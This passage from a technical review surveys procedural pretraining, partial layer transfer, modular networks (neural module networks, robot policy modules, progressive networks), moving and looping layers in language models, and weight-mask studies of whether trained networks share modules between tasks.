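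If the separate gains added up, full transfer would have gained more than 80 points. The copied MLP layers therefore did far more damage alongside the attention layers they had trained with than alone. Together, the two parts may form a complete copying system that is hard to retrain for anything else. The embeddings may also have contributed. In full transfer, every token starts with the same vector, the average of the source embeddings, while in attention-only transfer each token starts with its own random vector. Training on copying produced attention layers that make recall easy to learn, but an engineer who tried only full transfer would conclude that it teaches a network almost nothing about recall.

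Training first on nested brackets gave the opposite result. With full transfer, the model almost solved the recall task, but transferring either kind of layer alone did not help. The useful computation may be spread across both kinds of layer, or it may depend on the position embeddings, which the partial transfers leave out.

On other targets, full transfer could be much worse than no transfer. A network trained from scratch to sort ten numbers got 82.7% of the output right. Full transfer from copying lowered accuracy to 19.9%, while transferring only the attention layers raised it to 91.3%.

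Because different sources seemed to improve different parts of the model, Shinnick and colleagues also built a model with attention layers from a network trained to remove duplicates and MLP layers from one trained on the automaton. They tested it on recall, sorting and two kinds of addition. In one, reversed addition, the digits are written backwards, so carries move in the same direction as the model's output.

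| Copied weights | Recall | Addition | Reversed addition | Sorting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.3% | 59.1% | 76.4% | 82.7% |
| Duplicates, full transfer | 18.9% | 53.4% | 44.6% | 93.5% |
| Duplicates, attention only | 88.9% | 81.1% | 54.4% | 98.1% |
| Automaton, full transfer | 10.5% | 69.6% | 91.0% | 76.9% |
| Automaton, MLP only | 8.7% | 63.1% | 70.5% | 77.1% |
| Duplicates (attention) and automaton (MLP) | 94.4% | 80.3% | 82.9% | 99.4% |

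Only the combined model did well on all four tasks. However, Shinnick and colleagues chose this pair to illustrate complementary strengths on these same tasks, which favours the combination. On reversed addition, the combined model's lead over training from scratch is smaller than the variation between runs. On that task, the automaton's MLP layers mostly offset the harm from the other network's attention layers.

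Layers from two separately trained networks would normally have mismatched interfaces. They could work together here because training continued on all the weights, so the combined network is a good starting point for learning but does not work without further training.

### Ruling out simpler explanations

In image models, part of the transfer gain came from the scale of the pretrained weights. Shinnick and colleagues tested for this by randomly rearranging the pretrained weights within each layer, which keeps every value but destroys the structure. The share of the gain that survives is

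(accuracy with shuffled weights − accuracy from scratch) / (accuracy with intact weights − accuracy from scratch)

They used the best source and type of transfer for each target:

| Target task | Intact weights | Shuffled weights | From scratch | Share of gain that survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.9% | 17.2% | 11.3% | 7% |
| Addition | 87.8% | 61.0% | 59.1% | 7% |
| Reversed addition | 90.1% | 82.9% | 76.4% | 47% |
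| Sorting | 98.7% | 94.2% | 82.7% | 72% |
| Predicting a word in a children's story | 41.6% | 41.1% | 40.2% | 64% |

Weight scale explains almost none of the gain on recall and addition. It could explain most of the gain on sorting and on English, although its share of the English gain is very uncertain because that gain was only 1.4 points.

They also added random noise to the intact weights. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 left recall at 98.6%, but 0.05 lowered it to 50.8% and 0.10 to 32.9%, so the network's advantage depends on fairly precise weight values. This test is harder to interpret than shuffling because noise also makes the weights larger. With the most noise, sorting accuracy fell to 37.9%, less than half that of a network trained from scratch.

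Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Pretraining*, added two further controls. The benefit disappeared when they shuffled the symbols in the training sequences, which preserves how often each symbol appears. Extra training steps on symbols with the right frequencies were therefore not enough to produce the benefit.

The other control tested whether procedural data merely makes attention more selective. They measured each attention head (one of several parallel units in an attention layer) by its entropy,

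H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of attention that goes to position i. Low entropy means that the head concentrates on a few positions. In networks trained on procedural data, copying only the three heads with the lowest entropy kept the full benefit or even increased it, while copying the three with the highest gave about the same result as training from scratch. Jiang and colleagues then trained a new network on the recall task with a penalty that forced three of its heads to the same low entropy. It did much worse than the network with copied heads. What helps is where the heads direct their attention, and selectivity alone does not provide that.

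### Brackets before English

*Between Circuits and Chomsky* (Hu, Petty and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a formal language makes a good source task for real text if it has a hierarchical structure, as sentences do, and if transformers can learn it well enough to handle longer sequences than they trained on. Crossing brackets meet both conditions by the paper's criteria, and copying meets neither.

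They trained a model with 160 million parameters on each formal language and then on about 665 million tokens of web text. Crossing brackets gave the lowest loss on the web text. Copying never reduced the loss, however long the model trained on it, and random strings raised it. The theory does not fit every result. Brackets of a single type also meet both conditions, but they helped less than nested brackets of many types, which are harder for transformers to learn in general form.

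Briefly training a one-billion-parameter model on crossing brackets reduced the total tokens needed to reach the same loss from 1.63 billion to 1.10 billion, or by about 33%.

Hu and colleagues found that copying does not help with English, but they transferred whole models. In Shinnick and colleagues' small test on English, full transfer from copying also lowered accuracy, from 40.2% to 37.9%. These results may not conflict with the excellent recall of networks that inherited attention layers from copying, because those layers might still be useful for English without the rest of the network.

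Hu and colleagues also tested directly whether the model reuses what it learned from brackets. After training on brackets, they identified the half of the attention heads that mattered most for predicting them. They then trained the full model on English and removed the other half. The model predicted English better with the bracket heads than with a random half of the heads or with the half that had mattered less for brackets. This shows that heads that were important for brackets are still important for English, though they may have changed what they do during English training.

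### Web text, code and mathematics

Jiang and colleagues extended the tests to code and mathematics, using 124-million-parameter models for text and code. They first trained each model to remove duplicates, sort a sequence, or merge two sequences without duplicates. Only 2.1 million procedural tokens, 0.1% to 0.3% of the amount of target data, were enough to beat standard training. They also measured how much target data a model needed after procedural pretraining to match the final loss of standard training:

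| Target data | Tokens in standard training | Procedural tokens | Share of target data needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web text | 655 million | 2.1 million | 55% |
| Code with comments | 1 billion | 2.1 million | 67% |
| Mathematics problems | 1.6 billion | 10.4 million | 86% |

The experiment that found the saving in mathematics used about 0.6% as many procedural tokens as target tokens, so the 0.1% and 86% figures come from different experiments.

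The benefit persisted in a model with 1.3 billion parameters. Perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, fell from 28.8 to 27.3 on web text and from 3.45 to 3.36 on code. The model needed 66% of the web text and 75% of the code to match standard training, so the savings were smaller than in the 124-million-parameter models. These savings also required training on 82 million procedural tokens.

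The most useful part to copy depended on the target. Attention-only transfer worked best for code without comments, while MLP-only transfer worked best for web text, where it reduced the share of target data needed from 55% to 42%. Full transfer was best for commented code and for mathematics problems, which mix ordinary language with strict structure.

The result for web text is surprising because researchers often describe MLP layers as where language models store facts, and sequences of random symbols contain no facts. Jiang and colleagues do not explain it. They ran their weight-shuffling tests on the tiny models and algorithmic tasks, so better-scaled MLP weights could still explain part of the gain on web text.

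### Too much procedural training

An algorithm can generate unlimited procedural data, but training on more of it often gives worse results. Hu and colleagues found that each helpful formal language had an optimal amount of training, beyond which the loss on English rose. Friedemann, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) studied why in *Procedural Pretraining for Molecular Property Prediction*.

Their target tasks were to predict properties of molecules from SMILES strings, which represent molecules as text. In one experiment, they trained a model on crossing brackets for different lengths of time, then fine-tuned it on about 4,000 molecules to predict lipophilicity, or how readily a molecule dissolves in fat. The last column compares its error with that of a model fine-tuned from random weights, so a negative number is an improvement.

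| Training steps on brackets | Loss on brackets | Change in lipophilicity error |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 2.36 | −4.4% |
| 1,500 | 1.82 | −5.7% |
| 3,000 | 1.57 | −9.0% |
| 6,000 | 1.41 | −5.0% |
| 12,000 | 1.31 | +3.8% |
| 24,000 | 1.28 | +6.9% |

The lowest possible loss on these brackets is about 1.27, because several closing brackets are often valid. The benefit was greatest while the model's loss was well above that limit, and it turned into negative transfer as the loss approached the limit. Four of the five source tasks showed the same rise and fall. The exception was a more complex cellular automaton, which the model never learned to predict well and which gave no clear benefit at any length of training. At the highest budget, a few fine-tuning runs failed completely. Friedemann and colleagues left them out of the averages, so the averages understate the harm.

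When they transferred only the attention layers, the benefit from both kinds of bracket lasted even at the highest budget, so much of the over-specialisation seems to be in the MLP layers. But reversing sequences still lost its advantage after long training, even with attention-only transfer. Over-specialisation may also explain the copying result in the tiny transformers, since Shinnick and colleagues had trained those networks to copy almost perfectly.

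Over-training hurts transfer only for some source tasks. Jiang and colleagues found that removing duplicates and merging sequences transferred best to web text when the model had reached an intermediate loss on the task, whereas sorting transferred better the more completely the model had learned it.

Friedemann and colleagues also tested a more realistic procedure, which added training on 250,000 unlabelled molecules between the procedural data and the fine-tuning. Starting with sequence reversal lowered the lipophilicity error by 4.8%. On FreeSolv, which has only 642 molecules, four of the five source tasks increased the average error, though the differences were mostly within the variation between runs. A source task's resemblance to the target poorly predicted how much it helped. Reversal gave the best final results, although it has no obvious counterpart in SMILES notation. Brackets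 do appear in SMILES strings, but training on them gave only an early advantage in learning from molecules, which soon faded.

### Replications and larger models

Many of the positive results with language come from one or a few training runs. Riazhskykh, Luu and Bojar (2026), in *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining*, repeated the bracket experiments in six European languages, with three random seeds for each setting. For their smallest models, they tried four bracket languages and two tokenizers (the programs that split text into tokens), for 48 settings in all. Brackets helped with all three seeds in 20 settings, hurt with all three in 6, and gave mixed results in 22. If each run were equally likely to show a gain or a loss, about 6 settings would show consistent gains and about 6 consistent losses, so the benefit is probably real but unreliable. It was most consistent in English, the language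 that earlier studies had used, with gains in seven of eight settings.

Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026) present a more serious challenge in *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*. They reproduced a published experiment in which a 400-million-parameter model trained on cellular automata before about 9 billion tokens of web text, and perplexity improved by 5.4%. When they changed the standard deviation of the random starting embeddings from 1 to 0.02, the model trained only on web text improved by 9.0%, and training on cellular automata first no longer gave an advantage. They did not search again for the best amount of cellular automata data with the new embeddings, but the original pretraining seems to have helped mostly by compensating for a poor starting scale.

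With the best starting weights for each method, training first on brackets or automata still helped a 336-million-parameter model when it then trained on 50 or 100 million tokens of text, but the benefit disappeared at one billion. When Stern and colleagues instead kept total computation fixed, procedural data never beat ordinary text on validation loss. Even with only 100 million tokens of text available, repeating the text worked better than adding procedural data. An 881-million-parameter model trained on 50 billion tokens also gained nothing from brackets or automata.

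These results show that a comparison needs a well-tuned starting point for the model trained without procedural data. Earlier studies had not varied that starting point. The results do not directly contradict the savings Jiang and colleagues reported, because Stern and colleagues used different source tasks and devoted at least 1% of computation to procedural data in their fixed-budget tests.

The models also began to forget the procedural data as soon as training on text started. Mixing procedural data into every batch prevented this but did not significantly improve the models' predictions of ordinary text. Forgetting is therefore probably not the main reason for the lack of benefit, although the mixed-data runs were untuned.

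In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026) report more favourable results with the largest models so far. They trained models with 500 million to 7 billion parameters first on crossing brackets and then on up to 100 billion tokens of text, code and mathematics, and averaged their scores on ten benchmarks. Bracket training raised the average by 0.8 points at 500 million parameters, 1.4 at one billion and 1.3 at three billion. The same number of extra steps on ordinary text made little difference. At 7 billion parameters, the gain was 0.6 points. Most settings had only one training run, and the starting scale of the weights was the same throughout, so Stern and colleagues' objection still applies.

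Yamaguchi and colleagues found little sign that the models had inherited anything specific to grammar. Of the 12 combinations of training data and model size, up to three billion parameters, only one gave a stable improvement in telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. But the models predicted repeated lists of words better in all 12. This suggests that training on brackets mainly teaches a model to retrieve items from earlier in a sequence, which is also what the recall task requires.

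Yamaguchi and colleagues got their worst result from training first on removing duplicates, which lowered the benchmark average of their three-billion-parameter models by 7.2 points. The same task had been one of the best in Jiang and colleagues' experiments. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that it transferred poorly because it only requires tracking which symbols have appeared, not where. Over-training is another possible cause. Their models saw about a billion tokens of the task, several hundred times as many as Jiang and colleagues' smaller models needed, and Jiang and colleagues had found that the task transferred worse once a model learned it too well.

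The evidence about transferring separate parts of a network comes from much smaller models. Jiang and colleagues compared attention-only and MLP-only transfer in models of up to 124 million parameters, and their combined model had two layers. The best part to copy changed between those two sizes, from attention layers for recall to MLP layers for web text, but the target task changed too. None of these studies tested either kind of partial transfer in a model with billions of parameters.

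## Systems assembled from trained modules

Shinnick and colleagues' combined network needed further training before its two halves worked together. Other researchers design modules for recombination from the start, so that a new task needs only a new arrangement of modules that already work. Early systems of this kind answer questions about images or control simulated robots, and recent ones move or repeat the layers of language models.

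### Neural module networks

The questions "Where is the dog?" and "What colour is the dog?" both require finding the dog. In *Deep Compositional Question Answering with Neural Module Networks*, Andreas, Rohrbach and colleagues (2015) built a system that uses the same small network, or module, for that step in both. For each question, the system assembles a larger network from a shared set of modules. Most modules pass each other attention maps, which are grids with one number for each position in the image, where high numbers mark the relevant places.

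| Module | Input | Output | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| find | image | attention map | mark everything red |
| re-attend | attention map | attention map | shift the marks upward, for "above" |
| combine | two attention maps | attention map | keep only the overlap, for "and" |
| classify | image and attention map | answer | name the colour of the marked region |
| measure | attention map | answer | decide whether anything is marked |

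The 2015 paper calls the first module "attend". *Learning to Reason* (2017) calls it "find" and describes a later system with an added "compare" module, which takes two attention maps and image features as input.

A layout specifies which modules to run and how to connect them. Andreas and colleagues get it from an existing grammatical parser, which turns the question into a tree. Each leaf of the tree becomes a find module, each inner node becomes a re-attend or combine module depending on how many branches it has, and the root produces the answer. "Is there a red shape above a circle?" becomes:

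measure[is](combine[and](find[red], re-attend[above](find[circle])))

The word in square brackets selects the weights, so find[red] and find[circle] are separate modules of the same type. All the modules start untrained and learn together from images, questions and answers, without find[circle] being programmed to find circles. The same find[circle] weights are used in every question about circles, but the parser routes their output to different modules each time. A map of where the circles are is useful to all of those modules, so find[circle] learns to produce one. Joint training therefore creates the interface between modules.

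Andreas and colleagues tested the system on 244 yes-or-no questions about coloured shapes, which it answered by arranging eight modules in 164 layouts. It answered 90.6% correctly, compared with 65.3% for a network that read the whole question at once and 63.0% for always giving the most common answer. They then trained the system without the questions that needed six modules. It still answered 89.7% of those questions correctly, so the modules worked in larger arrangements than any they had trained in.

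On real photographs, the full system scored 54.8%, only slightly above the 53.7% of an earlier network. The full system includes a recurrent network that predicts an answer from the question. Without this recurrent network, the modules scored 42.7%, less than the 48.8% of a network that was not given the image. The parser discards some details that affect the answer. For example, it gives "What is flying?" and "What are flying?" the same layout, although the expected answers are "kite" and "kites".

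Parsing errors do more damage because they make the system use the wrong modules. Andreas and colleagues checked 50 parses by hand and found that the parser correctly handled 80% to 90% of simple questions about an object's properties, but often got complicated questions wrong. *Inferring and Executing Programs for Visual Reasoning* (2017) applied the same parser to a set of harder artificial questions. The parser often failed and fell back on a default layout unrelated to the question. For "What material is the big purple cylinder?", none of its output mentioned the cylinder.

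### Which layouts work on new combinations

In *Systematic Generalization*, Bahdanau, Murty and colleagues (2018) tested how much the layout matters when the modules stay the same. Each question is about whether one letter or digit is left of, right of, above or below another in an image. With 36 symbols and four relations, there are 36 × 35 × 4 = 5,040 possible questions. In the hardest version, each symbol that comes first in a question is paired with only one second symbol during training. The network sees a million training examples, so it does not lack images, but they cover only 144 questions, and it has to answer the other 4,896.

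For a question about symbols X and Y and a relation R, they connected three modules in two ways:

- Tree: m_R(m_X(image), m_Y(image))
- Chain: m_R(m_Y(m_X(image)))

The tree answered almost every new question correctly, while the chain did barely better than chance. Two general-purpose networks without a fixed layout, MAC and FiLM, had average error rates of 13.7% and 34.7%. The chain did well when its training data included all 5,040 questions, so it can represent the task.

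The difference probably comes from the input to m_Y. In the tree, m_Y always receives the image, but in the chain it receives the output of m_X, and it was trained on outputs for only a few values of X. A new pairing of familiar symbols therefore gives it unfamiliar input. Consistent with this explanation, the chain performed about as well as the general-purpose networks when Bahdanau and colleagues also gave each of its modules direct access to the image.

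All these modules share one image encoder, which may not be ideal. In *How Modular Should Neural Module Networks Be for Systematic Generalization?*, D'Amario, Sasaki and Boix (2021) tested networks with different degrees of modularity on three datasets. Adjusting the degree of modularity, especially in the image encoder, substantially improved performance on new combinations.

### Learning which module to call

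A system that learns its own routing would not need a parser or a hand-designed tree. *Modularity is the Bedrock of Natural and Artificial Intelligence* (Salatiello, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of routing. Hard routing switches each module on or off, which saves computation, but ordinary gradient descent cannot train an on-off choice. Soft routing runs every module and weights the results. Gradient descent can train these weights, but running every module takes more computation.

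Bahdanau and colleagues tried soft routing with only two options, the tree and the chain:

P(yes) = p · P(yes | tree) + (1 − p) · P(yes | chain)

Here p is the probability of the tree layout, which the network learns along with its other weights. They tested two designs of module. In the first, called Residual, the question word determines all the module's weights. In the second, called Find, it only rescales weights that all the modules share. The results are for the hardest version of the task:

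| Module design | p before training | p after training | Error on new questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual | 0.1 | 0.08 | 31.9% |
| Residual | 0.5 | 0.56 | 1.6% |
| Residual | 0.9 | 0.96 | 0.2% |
| Find | 0.1 | 0.00 | 47.5% |
| Find | 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.8% |
| Find | 0.9 | 1.00 | 0.4% |

The system settled on the tree only if the tree was reasonably likely from the start. Both layouts can fit the training questions, so the training loss does little to favor the one that will work on new combinations. A starting probability of 0.1 would also be high for a realistic problem, where the number of possible layouts grows exponentially. Bahdanau and colleagues note that earlier systems for learning layouts needed several thousand correct examples first.

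In another experiment, the tree was kept fixed and each module learned which words of the question to use. With one partner per symbol in training, the average error was 27.2%. With two partners, nine of ten runs were nearly perfect, but the tenth failed badly. With 18 partners, every run succeeded. More varied combinations can therefore make this kind of routing learnable, and in this case little extra variety was needed.

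### Robot modules and task modules

A robot that pushes a block has to work out where the block should go and which forces to apply at its own joints. Devin, Gupta and colleagues (2016), in *Learning Modular Neural Network Policies for Multi-Task and Multi-Robot Transfer*, gave these jobs to separate modules. For robot r and task k, the policy (the function that chooses the robot's actions) is:

action = f_r(g_k(o_task), o_robot)

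The task module g_k receives observations of the surroundings, such as a camera image. The robot module f_r receives the task module's output together with the robot's joint angles and velocities. Policies for the same robot share f_r, and policies for the same task share g_k.

Five robots and six tasks form 30 pairs, which would need 30 separate policies but only 11 modules, one for each robot and one for each task. Training on six pairs is enough to include every module at least once, but it would leave separate groups of modules with no partner in common, and nothing would make a task module from one group compatible with a robot module from another. Connecting all 11 modules through shared partners requires training on at least ten pairs.

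Even when modules share partners during training, a robot module might learn a separate way to process each task module's output, which would not help with a new pairing. Devin and colleagues discouraged this by limiting the number of units in the task module's output and randomly setting some of them to zero during training. They trained all the pairs at the same time.

They tested three sets of simulated robots and tasks, each time leaving one robot-task pair out of training. In the first set, the left-out pair was a four-link arm reaching for a black block. The arm had been trained to reach for other colours, and other arms had been trained to reach for black. With the task module for black and no further training, it ended 0.08 to 0.28 units from the block in four test positions. With the task module for another colour, it ended 1.65 to 2.41 units away, which was worse than a random network.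 In the second set, the left-out pair also pushed a block successfully without further training.

The combined modules failed at first on the third pair, a three-link arm pulling a drawer sideways, but learned the task with further training. A network trained from scratch made no progress unless the arm was also rewarded for moving its gripper towards the drawer. The combined modules learned without that reward, and faster than the network trained from scratch did with it.

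These results show that the modules can work in new pairs, but not how much training they save. Devin and colleagues trained on 11 of 12 pairs in one experiment and 8 of 9 in the other two, so they did not test the modules with most of the pairs missing. They also did not compare the modules with one ordinary network trained on the same pairs, which might have handled the missing pair too.

### Progressive networks

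Joint training is impossible when tasks arrive one after another. Rusu, Rabinowitz and colleagues (2016), in *Progressive Neural Networks*, freeze the network for the first task and build a second one, called a column, beside it. Side connections carry signals from the old column into the new one. If aᵢ is the output of layer i in the old column and bᵢ is the output of layer i in the new column, then:

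bᵢ = f(Wᵢbᵢ₋₁ + Uᵢaᵢ₋₁)

Training adjusts the new column's weights W and the side connections U. In practice, a small network called an adapter replaces U. It rescales and compresses the old column's signals, converting them into a form the new column can use. The old column's weights stay fixed, so its performance on the original task does not change.

The side connections run only from the old column to the new one. The new column can use anything the old layers compute from the new images, but it cannot feed them its own inputs. The old upper layers still take their input from the old lower layers, so the new column cannot fully reuse them as subroutines.

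Rusu and colleagues tested the method on altered versions of the video game Pong, on other Atari games, and on 3D mazes. They measured the average score over the whole of training, with 100% for a network trained from scratch on the target. Each cell gives the mean and then the median:

| Method | Pong versions | Atari games | 3D mazes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain only the output layer | 35% / 7% | 41% / 21% | 88% / 85% |
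| Fine-tune the whole network | 181% / 160% | 133% / 110% | 235% / 112% |
| Add a column beside a random frozen one | 134% / 131% | 96% / 95% | 185% / 108% |
| Add a column beside a trained frozen one | 209% / 169% | 132% / 112% | 491% / 115% |

Retraining only the output layer caused negative transfer in all three settings. Progressive networks had higher mean scores than full fine-tuning on Pong and in the mazes, but the medians are close, so a few large successes account for much of the difference. Even a random frozen column helped on Pong and in the mazes, so part of the gain there did not come from learning on the source task. The scores come from the best three of 25 runs for each method.

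To find out which layers the new task reused, Rusu and colleagues measured how strongly small changes in each column's signals affected the choice of action. For a signal h and a policy that gives the chosen action probability π, the sensitivity is:

F = E[(∂ log π / ∂h)²]

Comparing F for the two columns at the same depth gives each column's share of the influence. After training on ordinary Pong, a network learning a mirrored version reused both layers of visual features but had to relearn most of the layer above them, because the ball and paddle were in new places. On a zoomed version, it reused the first visual layer and learned new features in the second. On a noisy version, it relearned some of the first layer too. When a network trained on noisy Pong learned ordinary Pong, all the visual features transferred.

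Across 72 networks with two old columns trained on Atari games, transfer was worst when the new column relied entirely on old visual features and learned none of its own, and best when it added new features to the old ones. Rusu and colleagues suggest that old features can lead quickly to a mediocre strategy, after which training or exploration stalls. The measurements fit this explanation but do not test it, because the researchers did not force any network to rely less on its old features.

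Anderson, Shaffer and colleagues (2016), in *Beyond Fine Tuning*, also added untrained modules to pretrained ones instead of overwriting them, and got better results than standard fine-tuning on small datasets. Progressive networks become large because, without compression, their number of weights grows with the square of the number of tasks. They also need a label identifying the current task, because they cannot select a column on their own.

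### Moving layers between language models

The middle layers of a language model seem to hold its most abstract computations, so a way to move them between models would be valuable. *Neural Organ Transplantation (NOT)* (Al-Zuraiqi, 2026) copies three adjacent layers from the middle of a model and trains them on new text between the model's frozen embedding layer and its output head. The trained layers then replace three layers in another copy of the model. A final round of training adjusts the transplanted layers and the layers on either side.

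The paper reports large gains, but its baseline results are inconsistent. In one comparison on GPT-2, the transplanted layers reach a perplexity of 17.3, compared with 668 for LoRA and 1,352 for full fine-tuning. In another, the corresponding figures are 28.0, 38.5 and 35.5. LoRA's perplexity is therefore 39 times that of the transplanted layers in the first comparison, but only 1.4 times in the second. The paper also reports a perplexity of 1.00 for two larger models, which would mean they predicted every token of unseen text with near certainty. This suggests a fault in the evaluation, which used only 100 test samples.

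A more basic problem is that none of the baselines trains the same layers in their original place, so any gain could come from training a few layers on the new text rather than from the transplant. The final training also requires suitable text, which weakens the claim that the recipient needs no training data.

In GPT-2, the transplant worked best near the bottom of the network and worst near the top, as expected of layers trained to read directly from the embeddings. GPT-2's perplexity rose from 4.2 with one transplant to 18.9 with three. The method also did worse than LoRA on BERT and on T5, whose attention is not limited to earlier tokens.

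Yoon, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Learning*, copy smaller parts and do no training afterwards. They run two closely related models on the same problems and measure the average size of each weight matrix's output. They find the matrices for which this average differs most between the models, and replace the weaker model's versions with the better model's. Because the models are closely related, their interfaces are likely to be compatible.

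In Yoon and colleagues' most striking result, copying 16 matrices between two versions of Microsoft's Phi-3 model doubled accuracy on mathematics problems from 6% to 12%, compared with 8% for the better of the two original models. The test had only 50 questions, so these percentages correspond to three, six and four correct answers. The researchers tried five different numbers of matrices and chose the best using the same 50 questions. The models' answers were limited to 32 tokens, which leaves little room for a worked solution.

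With longer answers, copying the selected matrices from the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-2B into the base version closed 20% to 33% of the accuracy gap between them. At 512 tokens, for example, the base version's accuracy rose from 6% to 14%, while the instruction-tuned version scored 30%. Yoon and colleagues do not report a comparison with randomly chosen matrices, so it is unclear whether their selection method found anything specific to mathematics.

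### Running the same layers again

Repeating a block inside one model avoids the mismatch between two models, but the block has to accept its own output as input. *Inner Loop Inference for Pretrained Transformers* (2026) finds that uncontrolled repetition worsens results and attributes this to signals moving outside the range the layers normally receive.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Looped Transformers*, reduce this problem without changing any weights. If a group of layers turns x into g(x), the change it makes is F(x) = g(x) − x. Running the group twice makes roughly twice the change that later layers expect. Chen and colleagues instead take K smaller steps:

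xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + F(xₖ)/K

With K = 2, the model makes half the change, recalculates the change from the new position, and makes half of the new one. The total change stays close to that of one normal pass. The full method also mixes in the result of the normal pass.

The largest gain they highlight was 2.64 percentage points, on a difficult multiple-choice test with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Results depend heavily on which layers are repeated. In a smaller Qwen3 model, repeating four middle layers raised the average score over 16 tasks by 0.55 points, while repeating six lowered it by 0.82 and repeating all 28 lowered it by 27.73. *From Growing to Looping* (2026) also finds that the best four-layer blocks to repeat are usually in the middle.

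Routing causes another problem in mixture-of-experts models, where each layer sends a token to a few of its many MLP modules. When a block runs again on slightly different signals, its layers may send the token to different modules, which makes the repetition unstable. Chen and colleagues avoid this by selecting the modules once and repeating each layer before moving on to the next.

A repeated block adds no weights but takes more computation for every token. If a model has N layers and m of them run twice, the cost per token is about (N + m)/N times the original, or 1.25 times for 8 layers out of 32. Sukthanker and Cameron (2026), in *There Is No Free Loop*, therefore compared each looped model with an unlooped twin that had the same fine-tuning. The table gives average accuracy on two mathematics benchmarks:

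| Qwen3.5 model | Without the loop | With the loop |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion parameters | 44.2% | 48.3% |
| 4 billion parameters | 82.7% | 82.3% |
| 9 billion parameters | 86.5% | 85.9% |

Only the smallest model benefited from the loop. Easy benchmarks do not explain why the larger models didn't improve, because the 4-billion-parameter model also gained nothing on a harder set, where its average was 59.7%. Much of the smallest model's gain could be achieved with less computation by stopping its reasoning early enough to leave room for an answer, which raised the unlooped model's accuracy from 44% to 54%. When both models used this rule, the looped one still scored higher for the same computation, 57.3% to 54.8%.

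Sukthanker and Cameron's fine-tuning used less than half a billion tokens. They point out that larger models that benefit from loops learned to use them over far more training, from about 50 billion tokens for converted models to 7.7 trillion for one trained from scratch. Training a model to loop can also make it worse at an ordinary single pass, because both use the same weights. Shen, Zhao and Li greatly reduced this damage by training on the outputs of both the single and looped passes (*One Model, Two Paths*, 2026).

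*T2MLR* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) feeds the output of a model's middle layers for one token into an earlier layer for the next token, instead of repeating layers for the same token. A learned matrix translates the output into the earlier layer's format, and a gate controls how much of it enters. The gate starts closed, so adding the connection does not disturb a pretrained model at first.

They added this connection to a 1.7-billion-parameter model and briefly fine-tuned it on mathematics. Its accuracy on one benchmark was 39.9%, compared with 35.8% for the same model fine-tuned without the connection, and 18.0% compared with 12.8% on a harder one. In models trained from scratch, a connection spanning only about 20% of the layers often worked better than one spanning them all. The connection adds at most about 8% overhead per token when generating text, but much more during training,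 which by default passes each sequence through the middle layers up to 16 extra times. The comparison matched the training data but not the computation, so some of the gain may come from the extra computation.

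## Studies of whether trained networks share modules between tasks

In modular systems such as Devin and colleagues' robot policies, researchers choose the boundaries between modules. An ordinary network trained on several tasks has no predefined modules. If two tasks need the same computation, training might produce one module that serves both or a separate copy for each. A shared module would learn from both tasks' data, so an improvement on one task would carry over to the other, whereas each separate copy would learn only from its own task's data.

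### A network that learned addition twice

Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, used weight masks to find out which of these happens. They train a network on its whole task, freeze it, and choose one function that it performs. They then learn which weights that function needs by multiplying each weight wᵢ by a mask value bᵢ:

wᵢ′ = bᵢwᵢ, where bᵢ is 0 or 1

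As with hard routing, gradient descent cannot directly train the choice to keep or remove a weight, so the method trains a probability of keeping each weight and samples masks from these probabilities. Every probability starts at 0.9, and a penalty lowers it unless the function needs the weight. The final mask keeps the weights with a probability above one half. The mask can only keep or remove weights, because rescaling them could give the frozen network a function it did not have before.

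In the double-addition test, a network receives four two-digit numbers, a, b, c and d, and outputs the last two digits of a + b and of c + d. Each pair has its own input and output units. Both sums require the same function on the same range of numbers, so one adder would be enough. A feedforward network cannot send both pairs through the same weights at once, so Csordás and colleagues gave it one pair at a time. They also tested an LSTM, a recurrent network that feeds its activity back into itself at each step, so it could have added one pair after the other.

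| Network | Weights removed | Accuracy on a + b | Accuracy on c + d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward | those needed for a + b | 20% | 94% |
| Feedforward | those needed for c + d | 92% | 21% |
| LSTM | those needed for a + b | 2% | 100% |
| LSTM | those needed for c + d | 99% | 2% |

If the network had used a single adder for both sums, deleting the weights for the first would have ruined the second as well. Accuracy on the second sum stayed at 94%, so the network had learned addition twice. The feedforward network still had 20% accuracy on the sum whose weights were deleted, well above the 1% expected by chance, so some weights outside the mask also contributed to that sum. The LSTM separated the two sums almost completely.

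Csordás and colleagues also trained networks to add or multiply two numbers, with the same input and output units for both operations. In these networks, the two operations shared more weights near the input and output than in the hidden layers. They concluded from the two experiments that sharing depends more on whether tasks have common inputs and outputs than on whether they need similar functions. The amounts of sharing are hard to compare exactly, partly because multiplication used 3.8 times as many weights as addition.

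Csordás and colleagues also ran a test that resembles keeping upper layers and relearning the lower ones. They trained a network to classify handwritten digits in a series of tasks, each with the pixels scrambled in a different fixed order. A new first layer could unscramble the pixels, so every later layer could stay the same. For each new task, the researchers froze the later weights that earlier tasks used and reset the first layer. The network still filled its unused weights with new copies of the later layers, and shared weights only when it ran out of free ones. When the researchers set the starting probabilities to favour old weights, the network reused much of its later layers. The old layers were therefore suitable for the new tasks, but training did not lead the network to reuse them by default.

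Csordás and colleagues suggest that the difficulty is routing. To reuse the a + b adder for c + d, the network would have to convert c and d into the adder's input format and send the result to different outputs. In an ordinary network, the same weights have to both move and transform information, so learning a second adder may be easier than learning to move numbers without changing them.

Separate copies can also limit generalisation. Csordás and colleagues trained networks to translate all kinds of command, such as "jump twice", into lists of actions. They then learned a mask from examples in which "jump" appeared only on its own. These examples still contained enough information to work out all the rules, but the mask removed almost half of an LSTM's output weights for the jump action, and the masked network did much worse on combinations with "jump". The LSTM had apparently used separate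 weights for those combinations instead of one rule for all verbs.

### Dynamical motifs in recurrent networks

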